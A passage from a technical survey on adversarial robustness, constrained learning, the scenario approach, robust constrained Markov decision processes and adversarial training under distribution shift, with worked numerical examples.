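The vote is robust on the training images but might not be on new ones, so the reduction runs a second boosting loop around the first. In each round, it picks a small set of original images, builds a vote that is robust on those, and raises the weight of any variants of the other images that the vote gets wrong. At the end, it keeps a small random selection of these votes, just large enough for their majority to stay right on every variant. The final classifier depends on only a few of the training images, so the rest work like a test set. If it is robust on all the remaining images, it is probably robust on new ones too.

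This argument, known as sample compression, counts original images and not variants. The required number of training images therefore does not depend on $|\mathcal{U}|$ at all, whereas in earlier reductions it grew faster than $|\mathcal{U}|$ itself. The number of calls to the ordinary learner does depend on $|\mathcal{U}|$. Each loop takes a logarithmic number of rounds, so with $m$ training images the total is

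$$O\big((\log m+\log|\mathcal{U}|)^2+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

Some dependence on $|\mathcal{U}|$ is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues constructed perturbation sets for which every reduction needs at least $\log|\mathcal{U}|/\log(2/\varepsilon)$ calls in the worst case, unless the training set is enormous. Their construction uses a learner that meets the PAC requirement but corrects as few of its mistakes per call as the requirement allows. This lower bound grows with $\log|\mathcal{U}|$ and the upper bound with its square, and that gap remains open.

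Even a squared logarithm can be too many calls when each call trains a classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the attack described earlier may move each by up to 8 steps in either direction, which gives about $17^{3072}$ variants. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700, and its square is about 76 million, before multiplying by any constant.

The reduction also needs the full perturbation set of every training image. It doesn't have to store the variants if it can sample them with arbitrary weights, but engineers usually have only an attack that searches for mistakes. Montasser and colleagues proved that even if the attack finds a mistake whenever there is one, a reduction with only that attack and an ordinary learner may need to run the attack at least $|\mathcal{U}|$ times.

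A stronger learner removes this dependence on the number of perturbations. Some online learners, which process examples one at a time, make at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence that a model in the class labels correctly. With such a learner and a perfect attack, which finds a misclassified perturbation whenever one exists, $2(M/\varepsilon)\log(M/\delta)$ examples are enough, and the same number bounds the calls to the learner and the attack. For $M=100$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 37,000. But gradient attacks such as PGD can miss perturbations that a perfect attack would find.

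All these guarantees assume that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. This is a strong assumption, since no network in the CIFAR-10 results described earlier exceeded 51.7% accuracy under attack. Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), extends the reduction to classes without a perfectly robust member. Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, some problems are easy to learn but intractable to learn robustly, so no reduction can be fast for every problem.

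### Learning under constraints

Chamon and Ribeiro's result that constraints make learning no harder, mentioned earlier, rests on a simple learner. It minimizes the training loss among models that satisfy the constraints on the training data, and it needs

$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $C$ is a constant.

In ordinary learning, enough data makes the average training loss close to the true average for every model in the class at once. Constraints add so little difficulty because the same argument applies to the average cost they limit. For example, if a model keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% in training, its rate on new data from the same distribution will be at most $5\%+\varepsilon$.

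A constraint that should hold in every case generalizes differently. It is guaranteed to hold on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, with no useful limit on how large the violations in that fraction can be. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a million users, the model may break the requirement for 10,000 of them, and these could be the very people the requirement was for.

The sample size applies separately to each distribution in the objective or a constraint. Limiting errors for patients over 80, for example, requires enough data from those patients. Chamon and Ribeiro apply the same theory to robustness by limiting the average loss on images that an attack has altered, which they treat as samples from an "adversarial distribution". Their theorem assumes that this distribution is fixed, but an attack produces different images whenever the model changes. The guarantee therefore covers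 new images from the distribution used in training, but not a fresh attack on the finished classifier.

Chamon and Ribeiro come closer to a reduction for the separate problem of finding such a model. Like DALE, their algorithm trains on a weighted sum of the losses and adjusts the weights as it goes. Each round of training is unconstrained, so anyone with a good method for ordinary training can run it. In one experiment, a small network predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000 a year, and reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of its predictions. After constrained training, the network was insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set.

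This convenience has a price. The guarantee allows the objective to miss its optimum by a fixed amount

$$\varepsilon_0=\big(1+\lVert\mu\rVert_1+\lVert\lambda\rVert_{L_1}\big)M\nu,$$

where $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the optimal multipliers (for slightly tightened constraints), $M$ limits how fast the losses can change, and $\nu$ is how closely the networks can match an ideal class of functions. If $M=1$, $\nu=0.01$ and the multipliers add up to 9, the model may fall short by 0.1 however much data it sees. Demanding constraints have large multipliers, so the guarantee is weakest where the requirements are hardest to meet.

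The proof also needs losses that are convex in the model's output, and error rates are not. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) drop this condition in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* and find that the solution may then violate the constraint. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10%, and two classifiers are equally good at the best multiplier, one with no false alarms and one with 20%. The multipliers guarantee only that the average of the two meets the limit, but a deterministic algorithm returns a single classifier, which may be the one with 20%. Some earlier methods avoid this by choosing between the classifiers at random for each input.

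Rahimi and colleagues measure the remaining violation by a single constant, which depends on the problem and can be zero. They also show that for the very large model classes they study, no fixed sample size works for every data distribution, even without constraints. Showing that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning therefore helps little when the class is already hard to learn.

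Taken literally, these results make robustness and constrained learning reducible to each other in some cases. A solver for constrained learning does ordinary learning when given no constraints, and Montasser's reduction then turns it into a robust learner. But this never uses the solver's ability to handle constraints. Two problems can be reducible to each other simply because both build on ordinary learning, so a reduction is weak evidence that they are one problem.

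### Constraints met on a sample of conditions

Control engineers have a more direct way to treat constraint satisfaction as generalization. Suppose a designer must choose $d$ numbers, such as the settings of a controller, to minimize an objective. Each of infinitely many possible conditions, such as wind patterns, imposes a constraint on these numbers. In the scenario approach, the designer draws $N$ conditions at random and finds the best choice that satisfies those $N$ constraints. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that with enough samples this choice violates only a small portion of the other constraints.

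The best bound comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. Let $V$ be the probability that the chosen solution violates the constraint from a new random condition. If the constraints are convex in the $d$ numbers, then

$$\Pr\big[V>\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The outer probability is over the draw of the $N$ conditions. The bound holds for any distribution of conditions, and it is exact for some problems, such as finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip (slope, height and width), so $d=3$. With probability about 0.99999, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

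The bound works because at most $d$ of the sampled constraints determine the solution. Removing any of the others does not change the solution, so they act as a test that it has passed. Montasser and colleagues' proof uses the same idea when it makes a classifier depend on only a few training images. Robustness and constraint satisfaction are therefore mathematically connected, but the connection is a way to prove generalization on data from one distribution.

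With $d=10$ variables and a violation rate of $\varepsilon=5\%$, the smallest sample that brings the right-hand side to $10^{-6}$ or below is $N=643$. So if a designer samples 643 wind patterns and finds the cheapest settings that work for all of them, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that the settings fail for more than 5% of all wind patterns.

Lowering the violation rate takes many more additional samples than raising the confidence. Campi and Garatti give 581 samples for the same problem at a confidence of one in 100,000, which is 62 more for a tenfold improvement. At that confidence, cutting the violation rate from 5% to 1% takes 2,942 samples, and cutting it to 0.1% takes 29,513. This method cannot bring the rate to zero with any finite number of samples.

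Engineers still use the approach. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), it helps a controller plan under uncertainty. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies it to whole environments and bounds the risk that a policy falls short of its guaranteed performance in an unsampled environment.

Sampling whole environments comes close to domain generalization, but each domain then counts as only one sample. A medical dataset with millions of images from five hospitals therefore has $N=5$. With ten variables, the bound equals one for every $\varepsilon$, so it gives no guarantee. If the model is fixed and the designer only wants a performance level the model will reach in most new domains, then $d=1$ and the bound becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Getting this bound below the same one in a million at $\varepsilon=5\%$ still takes 270 domains.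 The new domains must also come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, which is doubtful if the first hospitals to share their data were all large university clinics.

The bound is even harder to apply to neural networks. Their constraints are not convex in the weights, and even if they were, the bound would require more than about $d/\varepsilon$ samples, which is 20 million for a million weights and a 5% violation rate.

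For constraints that must hold with probability one, Boero and colleagues trace the difficulty to the multipliers. The optimal multiplier at a data point is

$$\lambda^\star(z)=\frac{P^\star_\lambda(z)}{\mathcal{D}(z)},$$

where $P^\star_\lambda(z)$ measures how much the optimal value depends on the constraint at $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(z)$ is how likely $z$ is to appear in the data. A huge multiplier marks a situation that matters a great deal and almost never turns up in training. If no multiplier exceeds $\gamma$, the error of the dual problem shrinks about as fast as in ordinary learning, with $\gamma$ as a factor on the part due to the constraint. The designer can enforce this by capping the multipliers during training, but the model may then break the constraints at a price of $\gamma$ per unit of violation.

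In this way, training can give more weight to rare data, but reweighting has no effect on data with probability zero. Similarly, a requirement that must hold "with probability one" only has to hold with probability one under the training distribution, so it places no limit on behaviour in a domain that this distribution leaves out.

### A theorem with familiar words

In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) proved that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust". Both "robust" and "generalizes" have different meanings there than they do when robustness is compared with OOD generalization, so the result does not show that those two are one problem.

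They begin with a stronger property. Divide all possible examples into $K$ cells. An algorithm is robust in their sense if, whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the model's losses on the two differ by at most $\epsilon(s)$, where $s$ is the training set. For $n$ independent training examples and losses between 0 and $M$, the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on new data is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

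$$\epsilon(s)+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 cells, 100,000 examples, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about 0.12. This result connects stability under small changes to performance on new data, but it is useful only when there are few cells. Splitting the range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image in half already gives $2^{3072}$ cells. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also points out that the converse does not hold, since a model that generalizes well need not come from a robust algorithm.

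Xu and Mannor weaken the definition of robustness to get an equivalence. They call an algorithm weakly robust if there are collections of possible test sets, with total probability approaching one as the data grow, on which the model's average loss is never much above its training loss. The opponent now picks a whole test set instead of altering an image, and it can pick only from a collection that contains nearly everything likely to occur by chance.

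The collection may also depend on the trained model, which makes one half of the proof short. If a model generalizes, the test sets on which its loss is close to its training loss have probability close to one, so they form the required collection. In adversarial robustness, by contrast, the designer fixes the perturbation set before training, and the opponent may choose altered images that would never occur naturally. Weak robustness concerns only unaltered images, so a model can have it and still fail under almost every attack, like the ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier.

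"Generalization" also has a narrower meaning here, which is only that the loss on new data from the training distribution is not much above the training loss. A classifier that labels every image a cat generalizes perfectly by this definition. Xu and Mannor list training and test data from different distributions as an open problem, and conjecture that a similar bound holds with an extra term for the size of the difference. The theorem therefore concerns neither adversarial robustness nor OOD generalization. However, *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists applications of their earlier bound that include adversarial examples and invariant classifiers.

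### A vase on the worktop

The AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, the robot finds a vase there. Breaking it could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three.

No reduction can get around this. Two households could have identical training data even though one owner treasures the vase and the other wants it smashed. A learning algorithm given only these data must produce the same policy in both. If the policy breaks the vase with probability $p$, it fails with probability $p$ in the first household and $1-p$ in the second, so in one of them it fails at least half the time. More data of the same kind, a better optimizer or a solver for some other problem would not help, because the robot would still have no information that distinguishes the two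 households.

Each method above would need someone to supply what is missing. Montasser's reduction could make the robot robust to vases if the designer listed vases among the perturbations and specified the right action for each. Constrained learning would need a constraint on broken vases and data from kitchens with vases. The scenario approach could find the vases by random sampling, since a sample of 643 kitchens would almost certainly include some if 5% of kitchens had one, but the designer would still have to supply the constraint for each kitchen. If that constraint covers only spilled coffee, the robot can satisfy it in all 643 kitchens while breaking every vase.

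Some assumptions would settle the matter, such as that the robot should leave alone any object it doesn't need to make coffee. This rule would save the vase, but it might also stop the robot from moving a newspaper off the hotplate. The rule also adds information about what people want, which the designer has to get from somewhere other than the training data.

An algorithm can sometimes detect that information is missing, though a person still has to supply it. Montasser describes a method that trains a classifier on labelled data, then looks for other classifiers that mostly agree with it on the training inputs but often disagree with it on unlabelled test inputs. The method gives no answer where they disagree. A robot built on this principle could compare a rule that protects vases with one that ignores them, find that both fit its training, and stop to ask whether the vase matters. Plaut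 also recommends stopping to ask.

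## Proofs about keeping constraints when the environment is uncertain

Even if the designer has supplied the missing rule about vases, the robot must still keep it when its arm slips or its camera misjudges a distance. Control theory has an exact version of the idea that safety may just be robustness of constraints, so that a system is safe if no disturbance of an allowed size can make it break a rule. This works for fixed rules and bounded disturbances, but runs into difficulty when an agent must also maximize reward in an environment that the designer knows only approximately.

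### Distance from breaking a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle". It gives each trajectory a score as well as a yes-or-no verdict. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) defines the ideal score, the robustness degree, as the distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict, with a positive sign if the trajectory keeps the rule and a negative sign if it breaks it. The distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any moment, so a trajectory with a score of 1 still keeps the rule after any noise that moves each of its points by less than 1.

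This is adversarial robustness with a trajectory in place of the image and the verdict in place of the label. The allowed noise is the perturbation set, and a trajectory withstands all noise smaller than $\epsilon$ exactly when its score is at least $\epsilon$.

*Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that computing the exact distance is not feasible in general. Software therefore builds an approximate score from the parts of the rule. In the usual method, given in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), "and" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they combine, and "or" takes the maximum. If a car is 12, 7, 4 and 3 metres from an obstacle at four moments, it clears the rule "always at least 2 metres" by 10, 5, 2 and 1 metres, so the score is 1. A positive score still guarantees that the trajectory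 keeps the rule, but the score can understate the margin. For example, every position satisfies the rule that a car must be left of a line at 2 metres or right of a line at 1 metre, yet a car at 1.5 metres scores only 0.5.

A more serious limitation for control is that the score measures changes to a finished trajectory, so it doesn't account for how a disturbance partway through also changes the rest of the motion.

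### A braking car

A car travels at 12 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 2 metres short of it. The controller commands a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the brakes may deliver up to 25% more or less than that, so the true deceleration $a$ is between 6 and 10 m/s². The car needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop from speed $v$.

Suppose it starts braking 12 metres from the obstacle. If the brakes work exactly as commanded, it stops after 9 metres, 3 metres short of the obstacle, and its STL score is 1. With the weakest braking, it stops only when it reaches the obstacle, and its score is −2. The braking error moved the end of the trajectory by 3 metres, so a margin of 1 metre was not enough.

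A robust invariant set solves this problem. It is a set of safe states from which the controller always has an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever allowed disturbance occurs. For this car, with $d$ the distance to the obstacle, one such set contains every state where

$$d\ \ge\ 2+\frac{v^2}{12}.$$

During braking, the left side shrinks at a rate of $v$ and the right side at a rate of $va/6$. Since $a$ is at least 6, the right side shrinks at least as fast, so the car stays in the set. At 12 metres per second the boundary is 14 metres from the obstacle. Farther away, the car can drive in any way. If it brakes when it reaches the boundary and the controller reacts instantly, no allowed braking error can force a violation.

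Robustness and constraint satisfaction are one problem here, because satisfying the constraint means satisfying it under every disturbance in the set. OOD generalization is still separate, because the proof doesn't cover disturbances outside the set. For example, if ice cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², a car that brakes at 14 metres needs 18 metres to stop. Such sets are also hard to find for complicated systems. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the usual safety certificates are often too cautious or require known dynamics, while more rigorous reachability analysis takes a lot of computation.

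### Two solvable problems put together

The braking proof involves no reward. An agent that must maximize reward and respect a limit, without knowing its environment exactly, faces a robust constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_c^{\pi,P}\le\xi.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, the collection of possible environment dynamics, and $V_r^{\pi,P}$ and $V_c^{\pi,P}$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The policy must keep its expected cost within the limit under all dynamics in the set, and the reward it can guarantee is its lowest expected reward over the set.

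If we remove either requirement, the problem has a standard solution. With a single known environment, it becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each policy then produces an occupancy measure, a table of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Reward and cost are both linear in this table, and any weighted average of two policies' tables is also the table of some policy, so the problem is a linear program. It has strong duality if at least one policy keeps cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The designer can then subtract a correctly weighted cost penalty from the reward and solve the constrained problem through ordinary reward maximization.

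Without the limit, the problem is a robust Markov decision process. It is solvable if the uncertainty is rectangular, which means that the environment's dynamics in each state and for each action can vary independently of the rest. The robust value $v(s)$ of a state then satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

and dynamic programming finds it by applying the equation repeatedly. Rectangularity can be unrealistic. If one patch of a warehouse floor is wet, the next patch probably is too, but a rectangular set lets each patch be wet or dry separately, wherever that does the most damage. Relaxing the assumption is risky, though. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that under one proposed relaxation, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is in general NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a huge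 family of problems that are widely believed to have none.

The two solutions may not combine, because the environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost. The Lagrangian, which combines reward with cost weighted by a multiplier, is then a sum of values from two different environments, and no single occupancy measure describes it. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already noted that strong duality, which was proved for CMDPs, might fail for this reason. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) had relied on that duality and combined reward and weighted cost under a single worst-case model.

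### A counterexample with two states

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, found an example where it does fail. We can think of its two states as a robot at work and a robot on its charger. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step at work. It must also spend a minimum amount of discounted time charging. This requirement is equivalent to a limit on cost with the sign reversed. At work, the robot can carry on or try to dock. Docking succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and after one step on the charger the robot returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

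Let $x$ be the probability that the robot tries to dock at each step of work. The worst case for reward is a 75% success rate, because the robot then spends the most time away from work. The worst case for charging is 25%. The reward $R$ and charging time $C$ that the policy can guarantee are

$$R=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad C=\frac{2x}{8+x},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R=\frac{3}{1+C}-1.$$

The last equation describes a curve that lies below the straight line between its endpoints. This causes the duality gap, because penalizing charging can only select points that do not lie below a line between other points. If the success rate were known, the relation would be the straight line $R=2-C$.

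Suppose the robot must charge for at least 0.1. The best policy tries to dock with probability $8/19\approx 0.42$ and guarantees a reward of $19/11\approx 1.727$. In the dual problem, we multiply the amount by which charging exceeds 0.1 by a weight and add the result to the guaranteed reward. We choose the weight that makes the highest total any policy can achieve as low as possible. That weight is $27/11\approx 2.45$, and the last column of the table shows the totals it gives.

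| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed charging | Priced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dock | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Try with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always try | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755, while no policy of this kind that meets the requirement guarantees more than 1.727. The duality gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027, even though Slater's condition holds. The condition holds because always trying to dock gives more than twice the required charging time.

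Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, $21/22$, for a required charging time of 1. No policy can meet that requirement, because always trying to dock guarantees a charging time of only $2/9$, and their formula for the best policy gives a docking probability of 8. Their theorem is still correct, since the same formulas give a gap of $3/110$ when the requirement is 0.1.

An engineer who uses a penalty to enforce the requirement may lose much more than the gap of 0.027, because no penalty selects the best policy that meets the requirement. At any penalty below $27/11$, the best response is never to dock, which breaks the requirement. At any higher penalty, the best response is always to try to dock, and the guaranteed reward is then 16% lower than that policy's.

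However, Ma and colleagues point out that primal-dual methods may still converge when the gap is positive. These methods adjust the policy and the price together in small steps, so they can settle on a policy that isn't the best response to any price. In the robot example, plain gradient steps would not settle on the right policy, because that policy is a local minimum of the priced value at the price where the gradient there is zero (about 2.48). Adding a strong enough penalty on the squared deviation from the required charging time turns that minimum into a local maximum.

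### Duality for a different set of policies

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, proved that duality does hold if the agent may instead draw one deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Suppose the robot draws "always try" with probability 0.45 and "never dock" otherwise. Its guaranteed charging time then averages $0.45\times 2/9=0.1$ and its guaranteed reward averages 1.755, which closes the gap.

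In a CMDP this kind of randomization would gain nothing, because some fixed probability of docking would give the same averages. Here that probability depends on the environment: to match the mixture, the robot must try to dock with probability 0.42 if docking succeeds 25% of the time, and with probability 0.37 if it succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that randomizes at each step has to use the same probability in both cases, so it can't match the mixture in both.

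The two results therefore do not contradict each other. Ma and colleagues use the classical definition, in which the policy sets action probabilities in each state. The right definition depends on what the limit is for. The mixed robot never charges in 55% of its episodes, which may be acceptable if the requirement is about average energy use across a fleet, but not if an uncharged robot breaks down.

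Restoring duality also leaves the problem of finding the best policy for given Lagrange multipliers, which set the weight on each constraint. Dynamic programming does this by choosing the best action in each state from the current value estimates. Zhang and colleagues proved that in general no update of this kind converges to the correct combined value for every policy and every choice of multipliers. They found an exception for environments that, with probability $\beta$ at each step, can move the agent to any state, including a failure state where it earns no reward and makes no progress on its constraints. A move to the failure state is then the worst case for both the reward and every constraint, so the problem reduces to an ordinary constrained one with the discount factor $\gamma$ lowered to $\gamma(1-\beta)$. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $\beta\approx 0.053$, the discount factor falls to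 0.90, which halves the effective planning horizon from 20 steps to 10.

### Gradients that cancel

Most large agents learn by policy gradients, which change action probabilities in small steps that improve the objective. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) showed that these steps can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even when the penalty for violating constraints is weighted correctly.

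The example has two possible environments and two actions, and the agent should minimize its main cost plus a weighted constraint cost. The policy that always takes action $a_2$ has its highest main cost in one environment and its highest constraint cost in the other. Shifting some probability to $a_1$ lowers the main cost but raises the weighted constraint cost by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel and learning stops, even though always taking $a_1$ would give a lower total. After a small change to the example, always taking $a_2$ becomes a strict local minimum, so learning that starts from a nearby policy moves toward it.

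This can't happen in an ordinary decision process where the agent can start in any state. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it, and gradient steps can find that change. With two environments, a change that helps in one may hurt in the other, and the policy may improve only if the agent changes its actions in many states at once. Kitamura and colleagues proved that for any discount factor there are cases where the stuck policy is worse than the best policy by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. For $\gamma=0.9$ that is about 1.7, when each cost can total at most 10.

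### Methods that avoid the dual

If adding the gradients causes the trouble, a method could follow one gradient at a time. Kitamura and colleagues proposed the epigraph form, which sets a target $b_0$ for the main cost and treats it as one more limit. The algorithm reduces whichever cost exceeds its limit the most, then lowers the target if it finds a policy that meets every limit and raises it if not. They presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for these problems.

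An erratum to the paper now withdraws that guarantee. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues found an error in the proof, which also affects earlier work on robust decision processes (*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, 2026). Their counterexample has three states, two actions, two possible environments and no constraint. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the other, but a learner that starts from the first policy and takes small steps stays near it.

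The uncertainty in that example is not rectangular, but the constrained problem is hard even when the uncertainty in the dynamics is rectangular. Following the most violated limit amounts to letting an opponent choose which cost applies. The opponent chooses once for the whole process, not separately in each state, so the combined uncertainty is no longer rectangular. The 2026 paper proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard in a robust process with rectangular dynamics and several possible costs, one of which the opponent chooses in this way. For $\gamma=0.9$, this is true even if "near-optimal" allows an error of 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 10. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the limits is also NP-hard.

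Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, RRPO, also does without prices. It improves a constraint if the policy violates it by more than a tolerance, otherwise works on the reward, and remembers the best acceptable policy so far. After $T$ steps, its expected shortfall in reward is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+c,$$

where $c$ measures how far apart the possible environments are. The tolerance for violations includes a term of the same order as $c$. More training shrinks only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest when the uncertainty is large, which is when robustness matters most. The first version of the paper omitted $c$, and the authors added it after reviewers found an error.

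*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also removes the search over targets. Its method minimizes either the main cost divided by a large constant or the worst violation of any limit, whichever is larger. With the constant set to $2/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$, the best policy for this objective violates no limit by more than $\epsilon$. On four small test problems, the method ran roughly two to six times as fast as the epigraph algorithm. The paper also states that the method finds a feasible, near-optimal policy in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The 2026 hardness result implies that this guarantee cannot be efficient for every rectangular problem unless P = NP, so it must depend on extra conditions or on constants that can become very large.

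These methods can still be useful, because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and an algorithm without a general guarantee may do well on the problems engineers face. The 2026 paper also identifies conditions under which gradient methods find near-optimal policies. One is that each policy has a unique worst-case environment. Another, roughly, is that a single worst-case environment gives the highest cost for every action in every state, so a change that helps in that environment also helps in the others. But the designer must then check that the problem meets such a condition, in addition to choosing the uncertainty set.

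### What the failure separates

The table shows which standard tools are guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, based on a 2024 comparison by Kitamura and colleagues. The robust processes in the table have rectangular uncertainty.

| Tool | Constrained | Robust | Robust and constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | no | yes | no |
| Linear programming | yes | no | no |
| Prices with policy gradients | yes | yes | no |

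Dynamic programming fails under constraints because the best action in one state can depend on how much constraint cost the agent incurs in other states. Linear programming fails under uncertainty because the worst-case environment changes with the policy. Policy gradients can handle constraints or uncertainty alone, but not both together.

Duality can fail even without uncertainty. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider a limit on the highest cost at any moment of a trajectory, and prove that a duality gap can occur in a process with two states and fully known dynamics. "Always" rules in STL are limits of this kind, so the strict constraints that best fit the control-theory picture lack the duality that makes average constraints easy to handle. For the uncertain version of the problem, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' method uses the same kind of objective as Ganguly and colleagues' and allows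 a violation of up to $\epsilon$.

So constraint satisfaction can be described as robustness against an opponent who chooses both the environment and the penalty to impose, but this combines two solvable problems into one that is NP-hard in general. An engineer with good solvers for robust and constrained decision processes still has no general way to build an agent that keeps its limits throughout the uncertainty set and earns nearly as much reward as possible.

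## Controlled studies of how adversarial training affects performance under distribution shift

Researchers look for transfer between adversarial robustness and OOD generalization by training the same kind of model with and without adversarial training and comparing the two on shifted data. The results conflict, in large part because the kind of shift differs.

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows Ye and colleagues in dividing distribution shifts into correlation shifts and diversity shifts. In a correlation shift, a spurious feature takes the same values as in training, but its correlation with the labels changes, as with the colours in ColoredMNIST. In a diversity shift, the spurious feature takes values that never occurred in training, as when a model trained on cartoons has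 to classify sketches.

### Why an attack makes a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model in which adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. The inputs $X$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. The label is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$, where $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$ and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is zero on every spurious feature. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$, and an adversary perturbs the input by at most $\epsilon$ to maximise the squared error.

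As in the linear regression formula of Maurya and colleagues, the opponent moves the prediction away from the label by $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$ if the budget limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the change. Averaging the resulting squared error over the data gives Theorem 1, here with its terms multiplied out:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_q+\epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2,\qquad \sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2.$$

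The ordinary loss is $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the other two terms are the loss added by the attack. Since these added terms grow with the size of the weights, the best weights under attack generally differ from $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ and can be nonzero on spurious features.

In one example, two features each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The label equals the first feature, without noise, and the opponent can change the features by at most 1 in $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) norm.

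| Weights | Ordinary loss, correlation 0.8 | Attacked loss, correlation 0.8 | Ordinary loss, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| (0.35, 0.25) | 0.225 | 0.74 | 0.485 |
| (0.46, 0.25) | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training finds the weights (1, 0), which predict perfectly with or without the correlation but do no better under attack than always predicting zero. Among weights that ignore the second feature, (0.5, 0) does best under attack, but (0.35, 0.25) does better than that. Its ordinary loss is slightly lower because the second feature partly stands in for the first. The attacker also has to spread the budget over two features, and so can move the prediction by only 0.43 instead of 0.5.

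If the correlation drops to zero, the second feature contributes only noise. The weights (0.35, 0.25) did better than (0.5, 0) under attack, but their loss now rises to 0.485, almost twice that of (0.5, 0). The last row shows the weights that adversarial training would choose. Their loss without the correlation is lower than that of (0.35, 0.25) but still higher than that of (0.5, 0). This correlation shift is also a covariate shift as defined earlier, because the label still equals the first feature and only the mix of inputs has changed.

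The outcome depends on how the budget limits the opponent. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.8 and the budget at 1.

| What the budget limits | What counts as the size of the weights | Attacked loss, (0.5, 0) | Attacked loss, (0.35, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes ($\ell_1$) | Largest weight | 0.90 | 0.61 |
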